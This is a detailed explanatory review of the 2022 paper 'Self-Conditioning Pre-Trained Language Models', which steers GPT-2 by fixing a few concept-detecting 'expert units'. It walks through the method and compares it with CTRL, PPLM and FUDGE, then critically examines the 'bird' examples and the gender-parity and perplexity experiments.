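# "Self-Conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models" (ICML 2022): steering text through expert units

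## Controlling generated text before 2022, and the authors' first paper on expert units

Xavier Suau, Luca Zappella and Nicholas Apostoloff, researchers at Apple, presented *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2022. The paper describes a way to steer a language model's output towards a chosen concept without further training. The method finds individual neurons whose values rise when the concept is present in the text, then holds a small number of them at fixed values while the model generates. The researchers tried this on OpenAI's GPT-2, first to bring in concepts such as "bird", and then to even out how often the model continues a sentence with "she" or "he". The conference proceedings list the first author as Xavier Suau Cuadros, so some later papers cite the work as Suau et al. and others as Cuadros et al.

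### Language models, units and perplexity

A language model assigns probabilities to text. GPT-2 and its relatives are autoregressive, meaning that they go from left to right, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and give a probability for each possible next token in light of the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text x of T tokens is then a product, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write out as the starting point for their own model:

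p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Most of the GPT-2 experiments below restrict each draw to the ten most likely tokens.

GPT-2 is a transformer, a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's numbers further. Both parts contain linear layers, which compute weighted sums of their input numbers. A unit, or neuron, is one of these sums, and its activation is its value for a given token, so a ten-token sentence produces ten activations per unit. The Apple authors count the outputs of four linear layers in each block. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks with 9 × 1,280 such outputs each, or 414,720 units in total.

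Perplexity is the usual automatic measure of how natural a text looks to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁) )

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if each token were one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the model found the text more predictable. Researchers who steer GPT-2 usually score its text with a different model, the older GPT.

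But low perplexity doesn't always mean good text, because repetition is easy to predict. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) tested a crude baseline that adds a fixed bonus to every word on a topic list. It often collapsed into repeating the listed words, yet its average perplexity was 33.8, lower than the 37.1 of unsteered GPT-2.

### Steering as a product of two probabilities

Steering a model towards a concept c means sampling from p(x|c), the probability of a text given the concept, where the model only supplies p(x). Bayes' rule connects the two:

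p(x|c) ∝ p(c|x) p(x)

The first factor on the right is a detector, the probability that text x contains the concept. The second is the ordinary language model. The sign ∝ means the products still need rescaling to sum to one.

If a model could continue the prompt "On Saturday they went to" in only two ways, it might give "the shops" a probability of 0.9 and "the match" 0.1. A detector for the concept football might score them 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.045 and 0.09, which rescale to one third for "the shops" and two thirds for "the match". A third candidate, "football football football", would stay unlikely even with a perfect detector score of 1, because the model gives it a tiny probability p(x). Including p(x) in the product therefore keeps the text readable.

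The Apple authors call this a product of experts, after Geoffrey Hinton's 1999 formulation, in which several models each contribute a factor to one distribution. The term "expert" here is unrelated to mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to one of several sub-networks.

CTRL, by Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce, learns p(x|c) directly, without factorising it. They trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 GB of text, with a control code such as "Horror" or "Reviews" at the start of every training sequence. The user then picks a code to steer the output. After the opening words "A knife", the Horror code produces a scene with a scream in it, and the Reviews code produces a satisfied customer's review. Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips, and a concept that had no code at training time requires new training.

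Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wanted to leave the language model alone and attach a small detector. Their method is PPLM, and the version that matters here, PPLM-BoW, uses a bag of words: a hand-written list w₁, …, w_k for a topic. Its detector score is simply the probability that the next token comes from the list:

log p(c|x) = log( p(w₁) + … + p(w_k) )

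At each token, the program runs the model and computes this score. It then runs backwards through the network to get the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's keys and values raises the score fastest. The keys and values are the record of earlier tokens that the attention layers read. The program takes 3 to 10 small steps in that direction, runs the model once more on the altered record, and draws the next token. These steps alone produce nonsense, so Dathathri and colleagues also penalise drift from the unaltered model's predictions and blend the altered and unaltered probabilities before sampling.

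They tested seven topics with 20 opening phrases. Human annotators judged 11.1% of plain GPT-2 samples to be on topic, compared with 46.9% of samples made with the gradient steps, while perplexity rose only from about 40 to 44. In a head-to-head rating, a variant that also generates several samples and keeps the best scored 56.0% to CTRL's 50.0%, so a word list with no trained parameters roughly matched a model built for the purpose. Generation takes more computation, however, because every token needs several forward and backward passes.

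FUDGE, by Yang and Klein at Berkeley, leaves the inside of the model untouched and works on its output. It applies the product to one token at a time:

p(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁, c) ∝ p(c | x₁, …, x_t) × p(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁)

FUDGE uses a separate small network, the discriminator, to estimate how likely the finished text is to have the desired property if a given token comes next. It does this for each of the 200 most likely next tokens, multiplies each estimate by the language model's probability for that token, rescales the results to sum to one, and draws the next token from them. The discriminator learns to make these estimates from unfinished texts, each labeled by whether the finished text has the property. When the topic was "space", FUDGE produced the phrase "a mysterious ship". The word "ship" wasn't on the topic's word list, but it led to "Earth", which was.

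For topics, Yang and Klein's discriminator is a small recurrent network that predicts whether a given word will appear later in the text. They trained it on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium. A setting λ, which was four in their experiments, controls how many of the listed words the method aims for. Human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's outputs to be on topic, compared with 45% for PPLM without its sample-and-rank step. FUDGE generated the 420 test samples in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. FUDGE doesn't need access to the model's internals and can be reused with any model that splits text into the same tokens.

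In the slides for their ICML talk, Suau and colleagues group FUDGE and PPLM as methods with an external p(c|x). They hypothesize that a pre-trained model already contains a usable detector, so steering only requires finding it and increasing its activation. This is an empirical claim about the network's internals. Bayes' rule doesn't support it, because the rule holds for any language model, whether or not a few of its units track football.

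### Units that track a concept

The best-known precedent in text came from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews, without giving it sentiment labels. They then fitted a simple classifier on the units and found one that was especially informative about sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

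Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, and the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative. The 2022 paper uses the same basic idea: find a unit that detects something in the input, then fix its value to change the output. However, the evidence that fixing the unit changed the output was a table of samples, and the negative ones sometimes contained praise. Radford and colleagues suggested that this might be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Sentiment is also an unusually favourable case for this method, since it is present throughout a product review.

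In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made the search systematic for networks that classify pictures. They scored every unit as a detector for each of a large set of labelled visual concepts, from colours to objects such as lamps. The score is the area of overlap between the region where the unit is most active and the region marked by human annotators, divided by the area covered by either region.

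They also tested whether single units are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. They rotated one layer's representation, which keeps all the information but spreads it across new axes. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This is decent evidence that individual units are a sensible place to look for concepts, at least in the image classifier they tested.

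A unit whose activation rises whenever a tree appears might not help draw the tree. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore searched generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images, for the set of units with the largest causal effect on an object. They forced units off and on and measured how much of the object vanished or appeared. Switching off 20 of the 512 units in a layer removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but only shrank tables and chairs. To add doors to pictures of churches, they set 20 units to their fixed mean value for doors. Doors appeared on walls, in a style that suited the building, but not in the sky.

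### The 2020 paper

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, applied this approach to transformers that process text. Text has no regions to mark, so they defined a concept by two sets of 100 to 1,000 sentences each, positive ones that contain it and negative ones that don't. The sentences came from OneSec, a dataset that labels one keyword per sentence with its sense in the dictionary database WordNet.

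They assembled 1,641 concepts. In the 1,344 "sense" concepts, the positive examples use a keyword in one particular meaning and the negative examples don't contain it. In the 297 "homograph" concepts, the negative examples use the same word in a different meaning, for instance "chair" as a professorship versus "chair" as a seat.

To score a unit, they took its highest activation in each sentence and used average precision (AP) to measure how well that value separated positive sentences from negative ones. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it reaches 1 when every positive sentence ranks above every negative one. A unit with a high AP for a concept is an expert unit for that concept. In RoBERTa-L, a transformer with 221,184 units by this count, the median sense concept had 7 units with an AP of at least 0.95.

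Seven units out of 221,184 is a striking number, but the sense concepts are an easier test than they seem because their negatives never contain the keyword. A unit that responds only to the string "bird" could score perfectly. That shortcut doesn't work for the homographs, where the results are much weaker. With the authors' chosen cut-offs, RoBERTa-L had a qualifying unit for 197 of the 1,344 sense concepts (15%) and 15 of the 297 homographs (5%), although the homograph cut-off was more lenient (0.985 against 0.997).

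There is some evidence that the units follow meaning too. The authors compared the top 1% of units for different concepts and found that "chair" in the sense of a seat shared the most units with "table" and "bed", while "chair" in the sense of a professorship shared the most with "fellow" and "director", apart from the concept that contrasts the two senses. But the top 1% is over 2,000 units, far more than the handful of experts.

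In the 2020 paper's main result, Suau and colleagues linked a model's quality to the share of concepts that at least one of its units detects above the cut-off. They compared this share with each model's published scores on GLUE and SQuAD, two standard test suites for language understanding. The squared correlation, averaged over tasks, was r² = 0.833, compared with 0.408 for model size and an average of 0.826 when one task's scores were used to predict another's. They proposed using this share to rank models without the computation needed to fine-tune them on each task.

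This correlation deserves less weight than it got, because it rests on at most five models and the authors chose the cut-offs to maximise it. Different random splits of the tasks led to nearly the same cut-offs, but every split used the same few models. None of the five was a GPT-2, so the correlation is weak evidence about the models the authors later steered.

The paper covers steering in a short section near the end. In GPT-2 Large, the authors picked the units with the highest AP for a concept and forced each one to its median value on sentences that contain the concept. The forcing follows *GAN Dissection*, but they relied on the detection score to find units with a causal effect instead of searching for them as that paper did. As evidence, they gave example sentences, some of which they reused in 2022, along with a few failures on a concept that no unit detected well. They didn't count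 how often forcing brought the concept into the text, measure the perplexity of the generated text, or force randomly chosen units for comparison.

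## The 2022 method and its examples of induced concepts

The 2022 paper rests on the hypothesis that a pre-trained transformer already contains the detector p(c|x) and uses it when it generates text. Suau and colleagues define expert units as the neurons that contribute to p(c|x). As a proxy for this contribution, they measure how well a unit's activation predicts that the concept is present in the input.

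The proxy only works if units that detect a concept also help to produce it. "Self-Conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models" argues that they do because an autoregressive model takes its own output as input. Words about football become more likely once a text has mentioned football, so whatever detects football in the earlier text must somehow affect the next word. Holding the units that detect football at their usual values for football text should then make the rest of the network continue as if the text were about football, whatever the prompt. This argument is reasonable for the network as a whole but weaker for any single unit, since a unit could detect football without the later layers making much use of it.

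### Scoring the units

"Self-Conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models" defines concepts with positive and negative OneSec sentences, as in 2020. It uses more negatives than positives because sentences without a concept vary more than sentences with it. The average concept has about 1,500 sentences in all. The paper uses OneSec because its text comes from Wikipedia, which wasn't part of GPT-2's training data.

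As before, the program keeps only each unit's highest activation in a sentence, so that long and short sentences both yield one number.

Each block has 9D units, where D is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token. The two linear layers in the attention part have 3D and D outputs, and the two in the feed-forward part have 4D and D. For each concept, the program scores the units of all blocks and ranks them in one list.

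Good detectors are spread unevenly through the network. In 2020, Suau and colleagues counted the concepts for which each layer of GPT-2 Large had at least one unit with an AP of 0.95 or higher. The layers that expand to 4D had about 3.5 times as many such concepts as the first attention layers, and more than ten times as many as the layers that return to D. Early blocks had more than late ones.

The slides for the ICML talk by Suau and colleagues include six activations that make the score easy to follow. One unit reaches 0.83, 1.74 and 0.98 on three positive sentences, and 0.12, 0.06 and 1.01 on three negative ones. From highest to lowest, the order is:

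1.74 (positive), 1.01 (negative), 0.98 (positive), 0.83 (positive), 0.12 (negative), 0.06 (negative)

To get the AP, go down this list and stop at each positive sentence. At each stop, note the precision, which is the share of sentences so far that are positive. The first stop gives 1/1, the second 2/3 and the third 3/4. The AP is their average:

AP = (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.81

The unit falls short of a perfect AP of 1 because of the one negative sentence that scored 1.01. The slide gives an AP of 0.87, which is presumably illustrative, since these six activations don't produce it. With large sets of sentences, a unit that ranked them at random would have an AP of roughly the share of positives, so less than 0.5 when most sentences are negative.

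A unit scores high only if its activation rises when the concept is present. The output of a linear layer can be negative, and a unit whose output reliably fell when the text was about football would carry just as much information about football, but it would rank low.

### Fixing the units

To steer the model, the program takes the k units with the highest AP for concept c and overwrites their outputs. Suau and colleagues write this as their equation (2):

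do(c, k): { z_m := E[ z_m | b = 1 ] for all m in Q_k }

Here z_m is the output of unit m, b = 1 means that the sentence contains the concept, and Q_k is the set of the top k units. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, where it means that an experimenter sets a variable instead of observing it. The method estimates the expected value E as a plain average over only the positive sentences. For the unit on the slides, this average is (0.83 + 1.74 + 0.98) / 3 ≈ 1.18. The 2020 rule would have used the median, 0.98, which is slightly below the value this unit reached on one of the negative sentences.

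The unit then outputs 1.18 at every token, regardless of its input. The paper's code attaches small functions to the model that replace the chosen outputs each time it runs. Removing these functions restores the original model because its weights never change.

The fixed value is high because it averages the unit's maximum output in each sentence. Suppose a unit outputs 0.10, 0.00, 0.83 and 0.20 over a four-token sentence about birds. The sentence enters the average as 0.83, although the unit's mean over the four tokens is about 0.28. The intervention therefore holds the unit near its usual peak at every token, whereas even in a text full of references to birds, the unit might reach that peak on only a few words. The paper describes the units as taking the values they typically have when the concept is present, which suggests a weaker intervention than this.

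### Cost, and what "no extra parameters" leaves out

"Self-Conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models" estimates that finding the units for one concept takes about 37 seconds with a GPU or 113 seconds on a CPU. The whole search wasn't timed. The estimate multiplies a published benchmark of 16 milliseconds per 128-token sentence on a V100 GPU, or 67 on a CPU, by 1,500 sentences, which gives 24 and 100 seconds. Computing the AP of every unit adds 13 seconds on a CPU. The benchmark is for "GPT2", the software library's name for the smallest version of the model, so GPT-2 Large probably takes longer. Even several times 37 seconds would be short compared with fine-tuning GPT-2 on 40,000 sentences, which the paper puts at about 15 minutes per pass through the data.

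Steering also adds little compute to generation, since it only overwrites a few numbers in each forward pass. In the paper's tests, the method generated text 7.3 times faster than PPLM-BoW on the same GPU, and about as fast as FUDGE.

In the abstract, Suau and colleagues describe the method as effective "without fine-tuning or using extra parameters". That is accurate in that they train nothing. But the method still needs labelled sentences, with a minimum of 200 per concept in the paper, whereas PPLM-BoW needs only a list of words. It also stores k fixed values estimated from those sentences, which one could reasonably call parameters, although there are only a few dozen. The unit numbers don't carry over to another network, so every new model requires a new search, whereas FUDGE's discriminator is reusable.

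The method ranks the units but has no rule for how many to fix, so the user also has to choose this number, k. The examples use values from 20 to 200.

### "Bird", from no effect to collapse

The main example uses GPT-2 Large with the prompt "Once upon a time" and the WordNet concept of a bird as an egg-laying vertebrate. Suau and colleagues give one text for each of five values of k:

| Units fixed (k) | Share of all units | What the text contains |
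|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | A friend who used to teach high school English |
| 40 | 0.009% | Treasures worth a lot of money, and a horse |
| 60 | 0.015% | "an invasion of house sparrows", then broken grammar |
| 80 | 0.019% | Ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings" |
| 200 | 0.048% | Birds that chase each other, then the word "bird" over and over |

"Self-Conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models" describes this as a gradual increase that saturates at about 200 units. The texts fit that description, but with only one per setting, it's hard to tell a trend from chance. Another sample at k = 40 might have included a bird. There is also no text between 80 and 200 units, so the collapse could begin anywhere in that range.

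The theory behind the method does not predict this collapse. If the program sampled from the product p(c|x) p(x), the factor p(x) would keep strings like "bird bird bird" rare. But the program never computes this product. It alters the network that supplies p(x), so stronger steering degrades the factor that should keep the text readable.

"Self-Conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models" predicts this when k is large. For small k, it argues that p(x) should hardly change, since k is tiny compared with the number of units. However, 200 is also tiny compared with the model's 414,720 units, and the text is already unreadable at k = 200. The share of units is therefore a poor measure of how much the intervention disturbs the model. The product of experts seems to me more a motivation for the method than a derivation of it.

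### Other concepts, and a failure

Most of the other examples use the prompt with which OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, with 60 units fixed. The text for "gold" mentions "one of the most beautiful forms of gold", and the one for "retirement" mentions a pension paid by the CIA. The text for "elevator" never uses the word, but its scientists experience "unusual levitation and deceleration" that lifts them a few hundred feet and drops them again. Readers could disagree about whether this counts as an elevator, because there is no score for the presence of a concept. The paper calls these results qualitative and doesn't report how many texts were generated or how many contained the concept.

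The two senses of "lead" are a harder case. Steered with units for being ahead in a race, the model continues "Once upon a time" with a left-hander who starts at the front and a man who rises to the podium. With units for the metal, it describes a layer on a nickel base, along with zinc, copper and chrome. Suau and colleagues conclude that the steering depends on a word's meaning, not on the presence of a keyword.

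Neither text contains the word "lead", so the units do more than insert a keyword. But the second text is about metals in general, and a reader who didn't know the target would be unlikely to guess lead. Units that respond to the vocabulary of metallurgy or sport would be enough to produce both texts. The negative sentences for these concepts came from other words, so finding the units did not require separating the two senses of "lead".

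The method failed on one sense of "work", for which the best unit in GPT-2 Large had an AP of only 0.85. At k = 40, the text is already ungrammatical and has no clear connection to work. At k = 70 it mentions tools and a work bench, and at k = 100 it breaks down into "WORK WORK WORK". The authors present this as what happens when a model has no good detector for a concept.

That may be right, but it rests on a single failure from near the bottom of the range. In the list that Suau and colleagues published in 2020, only five of the 1,344 sense concepts had a lower best AP in GPT-2 Large. The successful examples all had a best AP of about 0.987 or more, and no example falls in between, so we can't tell from the texts how good a detector needs to be.

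The low AP could also come partly from the data. The authors picked negative sentences whose labelled keyword was a different word, but those sentences could still contain "work". The five concepts below "work" include senses of "time", "year" and "use", which are also very common words.

The paper's appendix also compares the method with FUDGE and PPLM-BoW, using one text from each for the concept "football" after the unicorn prompt. With 20 units fixed, the method produces a text in which the unicorns become expert players and get their own league. FUDGE's text only mentions that the herd was "about a football field away" from a village, and PPLM-BoW's ends in dozens of repetitions of "football". The authors say they cherry-picked all three from the best outputs, and one text per method isn't enough to rank the methods.

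Nearly all of these texts are older than the 2022 method. The "bird" and "lead" texts appear word for word in the 2020 paper, as do the unicorn stories apart from the football comparison. In 2020 the authors reported using nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and fixing units at their median. In 2022 they reported drawing from the ten most likely tokens in all experiments, and they defined the fixed value as a mean. Two different random procedures are unlikely to produce identical sentences, so at least one of these descriptions doesn't fit the texts. Most likely the authors carried the texts over from 2020. The examples are still real, but they probably illustrate the older variant of the method, so the 2020 settings are the better starting point for reproducing them.

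### Testing the ranking

The 2022 paper adds a comparison with other sets of units, which the 2020 paper lacked. There are about 10¹³⁶ ways to choose 30 units from GPT-2 Large, too many to test, so Suau and colleagues compared the top 30 units with the next 30, the 30 after that, and so on down the ranking. They also tested ten random sets of 30 and the model without any intervention.

They ran this test on two prompts. After "The nurse said that", they fixed units for the concept "man" and measured the probability of "he". After "The doctor said that", they fixed units for "woman" and measured the probability of "she". In both cases, fixing the top 30 units gave the highest probability, and the probability tended to be lower for units further down the ranking.

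This is better evidence than any of the sample texts, because it measures an effect and includes a control. The random units also get values averaged from per-sentence maxima, so the top group's advantage can't come merely from pushing 30 units above their usual level. But the test covers only two closely related concepts, on one prompt each, with a single value of k. The paper's conclusion that expert units do better than "any other set of units" goes well beyond this evidence.

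The decline is uneven. For "man" the probability rises again at units 121 to 150, and for "woman" at units 91 to 120. "Self-Conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models" offers two possible explanations: the ranking may miss some good units, or units may work in combination, in which case they should be chosen jointly. The first would be unsurprising, since AP only measures how well a unit detects a concept. A unit ranked 130th could easily influence the next word more than one ranked tenth. The paper doesn't test the units one by one, so the cause of these rises remains unknown.

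The authors list the same issue among the method's limits. Taking the top k units from a list treats the units as independent, and the authors suggest that studying them jointly might make it possible to capture more abstract concepts, such as poetry or a formal style. They also note that the method depends on the quality of its sentences, and that OneSec contains inconsistencies.

Their last technical limit is that the method works in only one direction, because setting expert units to zero did not effectively remove a concept from the text. They give no figures or examples for this, and later researchers measured it. In *GAN Dissection*, by contrast, switching units off did remove some kinds of object from images. One possible reason for the difference is that zero isn't an "off" position for the output of a linear layer, which can be positive or negative and may normally have another value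 when the concept is absent. Another is that other units may carry the same information, so the concept would still be available to the rest of the network after the best detectors were set to zero.

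## The gender parity experiment and the perplexity comparison

In the largest experiment in the 2022 paper, Suau and colleagues measured how many units they had to fix before GPT-2 continued a sentence about, for example, a nurse with "he" as often as with "she", and how natural the text looked at that point. They ran the same test on FUDGE and PPLM-BoW. All three methods steered GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, because FUDGE's ready-made discriminator was trained on that model's text. GPT-2 Medium has 24 blocks of width 1,024, so by the paper's counting method it has 24 × 9 × 1,024 = 221,184 units.

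### The prompts and the measure

The prompts come from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which used them to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias. Each prompt puts an occupation into a template, as in "The nurse said that" or "The guitarist cried because". Suau and colleagues combined 17 templates with 61 occupations, of which 25 have a female stereotype, 26 a male one and 10 neither. That makes 1,037 prompts, the number in the main text. The appendix gives 1,034, which is probably a mistake.

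For each prompt and each strength of steering, the authors generated 100 continuations and estimated how likely the model was to produce "she" or "her" and how likely it was to produce "he" or "his". The bias is the difference between the two:

Δp = p(she) − p(he)

The parity point is the strength at which Δp is zero. If a prompt makes "he" more likely, the program fixes more and more units for the concept "woman" until the two pronouns are equally likely. If it makes "she" more likely, the program does the same with units for "man". The authors varied k from 0 to 300, λ for FUDGE from 1 to 12, and the gradient step size for PPLM-BoW from 0 to 1.

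Vig and colleagues had measured bias on these prompts differently. They read the exact probability of the next word from the model, without generating any text, and divided one pronoun's probability by the other's. In their example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that", so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. The corresponding Δp, the difference between the two probabilities, would be 0.193.

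Both measures show parity when the two pronouns are equally likely. Unlike the ratio, however, the difference also goes to zero when both pronouns disappear, which isn't parity in any useful sense. In the appendix, Suau and colleagues note that PPLM-BoW's Δp goes to zero because both probabilities collapse.

### How precise a parity point is

With only 100 continuations, Δp has a noticeable sampling error. If each continuation counts as "she", "he" or neither, the standard error is

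√( (p(she) + p(he) − Δp²) / 100 )

If 40 of the 100 continuations contain "she" and 40 contain "he", the estimate of Δp is zero with a standard error of √(0.8/100) ≈ 0.09, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.18. The standard error is smaller if fewer continuations contain a pronoun, and it is at most 0.1.

The published parity points include fractional values such as 15.30 units. Only whole units can be fixed, so these values must come from interpolating between the numbers of units that the authors tested. Suppose Δp is −0.20 with 10 units fixed and 0.10 with 30. A straight line between these points crosses zero at 23.3 units. An error of 0.10 in the second estimate would move the crossing to 20 or 30 units, depending on the error's direction.

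The parity point of a single prompt is therefore a rough estimate, especially if the prompt had little initial bias. The medians are much more reliable because the errors of hundreds of prompts largely cancel out.

### Results at parity

Suau and colleagues report each result as a median, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in parentheses. Self-BLEU-3 measures how many three-word sequences the texts in a set share, so lower values mean more varied text.

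| At the parity point | Expert units | FUDGE | PPLM-BoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, "woman" | k = 15.30 (1.00, 19.23) | λ = 1.20 (0.26, 2.96) | step 0.24 (0.03, 0.29) |
| Strength, "man" | k = 3.85 (1.00, 14.64) | λ = 1.56 (0.22, 7.72) | step 0.08 (0.00, 0.25) |
| Perplexity, "woman" | 69.50 (63.43, 71.72) | 85.40 (83.80, 92.49) | 288.19 (202.16, 502.35) |
| Perplexity, "man" | 64.62 (63.54, 65.02) | 83.29 (81.60, 129.09) | 262.48 (153.82, 411.49) |
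| Self-BLEU-3, "woman" | 0.14 (0.13, 0.15) | 0.29 (0.25, 0.40) | 0.67 (0.18, 0.83) |
| Self-BLEU-3, "man" | 0.13 (0.13, 0.14) | 0.31 (0.25, 0.64) | 0.26 (0.18, 0.77) |

Fifteen units are about 0.007% of the model, and the authors write that they were surprised the number was so small. The abstract's claim that "as little as 3 units" can steer GPT-2 Medium presumably comes from the 3.85 for "man".

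Three or four units are enough here because the task is much easier than the "bird" example, in which 40 units in the larger model produced a text without a bird. The model already uses both pronouns, and the intervention only has to shift the balance between them. At least a tenth of the prompts needed no more than one unit, so they must have started close to parity. Prompts with a strong initial bias needed more units, which makes the low figure less impressive. Inducing "man" took more than 20 units for 16 prompts, 15 of them about nurses. For "woman" there were 38 such prompts, with warriors and priests at the top of the list.

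### Where the perplexity gap comes from

Suau and colleagues measured the perplexity of all generated text with the older GPT model. At parity, the median is 16 points lower with expert units than with FUDGE for "woman", and 19 points lower for "man". Their slides report a gap of 20, with 65 for expert units and 85 for FUDGE, but the first figure matches the expert-unit median for "man" and the second matches FUDGE's median for "woman".

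Suau and colleagues suggest that the advantage might come from using a mechanism the model already has, which would balance the concept against readable text better than an external detector does. In the appendix, however, they observe that perplexity follows a similar trend for expert units and FUDGE as the steering gets stronger. They therefore claim only that expert units reach parity before perplexity has risen very far, not that fixing units raises perplexity less at every strength. The broader claim would be hard to define, because k and λ have no common scale.

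The 10th percentiles suggest that much of the gap has a cause other than steering. For "woman", FUDGE's 10th percentile for λ is 0.26, which is very weak compared with the four that Yang and Klein used. For expert units, the 10th percentile is a single unit. With so little steering, both programs should produce text much like plain GPT-2 Medium's, with about the same perplexity. But the 10th percentiles for perplexity are 83.80 for FUDGE and 63.43 for expert units. For "man", they are 81.60 and 63.54.

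This comparison assumes that the prompts with the lowest perplexity needed the weakest steering. That is likely, since perplexity rises with steering strength for both methods. If so, the two programs' perplexities already differed by about 20 points when they were barely steering, and most of the gap at the median is unrelated to how well each method steers. From the 10th percentile to the median, perplexity rises by 6.1 points for expert units and 1.6 for FUDGE when inducing "woman", and by 1.1 and 1.7 respectively when inducing "man". By that measure, FUDGE does better on "woman", and the two are about equal on "man".

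The authors ran FUDGE with its own code's default settings, and a difference in those settings, such as text length, could produce a constant offset. It's also possible that FUDGE raises perplexity by 20 points as soon as it is switched on. The lowest λ in the authors' stated range is 1, so a value like 0.26 must come from interpolation, and the perplexity paired with it may have been measured at λ = 1.

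The perplexity of each program with steering switched off would settle this, but the paper plots perplexity against strength without stating that number in the text. Judging by the results for a single unit, it's probably about 63 for the paper's own setup. Anyone who repeats the comparison should first check that both programs give the same perplexity at zero strength.

A constant offset can't explain the perplexity gap on the hardest prompts, though. For "man", FUDGE's perplexity is 129.09 at the 90th percentile and reaches about 150 on some prompts, while the highest value for expert units on any prompt is 80.36. So expert units seem to have a real advantage on prompts where FUDGE needs strong conditioning.

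### The one-word lists

The test favours expert units because the score counts pronouns, while FUDGE and PPLM-BoW each got a list with a single word, "woman" or "man". How strongly FUDGE has to steer the text depends on its target words. Steering it towards "woman" later in the text may make "she" somewhat more likely, but only as a side effect. PPLM-BoW tries to produce "woman" as the very next word, which makes little sense after "The warrior desired that".

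Expert units, by contrast, are identified using example sentences. Sentences about women usually also contain "she" and "her", so some of the units with the highest AP may respond to the words the test counts.

Suau and colleagues concede that a richer word list might improve both rivals, but say it isn't obvious how to choose one. That's a fair point for topics like "politics", but the obvious list for this test is "she" and "her", or "he" and "his". Giving the rivals these words would be fair, even if it tunes them to the score, because the task is to balance those pronouns.

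The result for PPLM-BoW is the least informative of the three. In Suau and colleagues' experiments, its median step size at parity for "woman" was 0.24, eight times the 0.03 used for their football text, which was already very repetitive. Dathathri and colleagues had seen perplexity rise only slightly with proper word lists. The perplexity of 288 therefore mostly reflects a step size far outside the method's normal range and a word list that doesn't suit the task.

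The short lists also explain much of the result on repetition. Suau and colleagues measured the probability that each method produced the word "woman" or "women" when inducing "woman", and "man" or "men" when inducing "man". Even for prompts that needed strong steering, expert units left this probability close to that of the unsteered model. At parity, it was over 0.5 for FUDGE and over 0.9 for PPLM-BoW. (An earlier preprint gave over 0.9 for FUDGE.) Expert units can therefore change the pronouns without filling the text with the word "woman", but "woman" was the only word the other two methods had been set up to produce.

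Self-BLEU measures variety more broadly because it counts all repeated phrases. Averaged over 1,000 random sets of 100 sentences, it was lowest with expert units for both concepts. It also stayed roughly at the level of unsteered text well beyond the parity point, so a user who fixes somewhat too many units wouldn't lose much variety. This is probably the method's best result in the comparison, although the one-word lists affect it too, because texts that keep repeating "woman" will share more phrases with each other.

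### What perplexity measures here

Even a fair gap in perplexity would only mean that one set of texts is more predictable to GPT than another. For example, in their poetry tests, Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 Medium the first lines of Shakespeare's closing couplets and scored the second lines with GPT. The model's completions had a perplexity of 44.3 and Shakespeare's had 333.8, which Yang and Klein attribute to scoring models intended for more modern English. The differences between FUDGE and expert units are far smaller, and without human ratings it's unclear whether a reader would notice them.

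The test also doesn't measure whether GPT-2 keeps its general abilities while some of its units are fixed. Measuring that would require comparing the perplexity of the altered and original models on ordinary human text. Instead, the altered model generated text, and a separate, unaltered model scored it. A model could lose a good deal of knowledge and still score well by writing simple, predictable sentences.

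In the abstract of the 2021 preprint, Suau and colleagues described the method as "maintaining the model's perplexity", which sounds like a claim about the model itself. In the published abstract, they write instead that it reaches parity "at a lower perplexity" than FUDGE and PPLM-BoW. The new wording fits the experiment better because the experiment compares texts generated by the three methods. If the unsteered value is about 63, the old claim would be roughly true of the generated text, with median perplexity rising by only a point or two for "man" but by about 10% for "woman".

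### Initial bias and the number of units

The more a prompt favours one pronoun, the more units it should take to reach parity. To check this, "Self-Conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models" averages the initial Δp and the parity point over all the prompts for each occupation, then correlates the two. The correlation was r = −0.806 for "woman" and 0.650 for "man". It is negative for "woman" because a lower Δp means a stronger preference for "he", which takes more units to offset.

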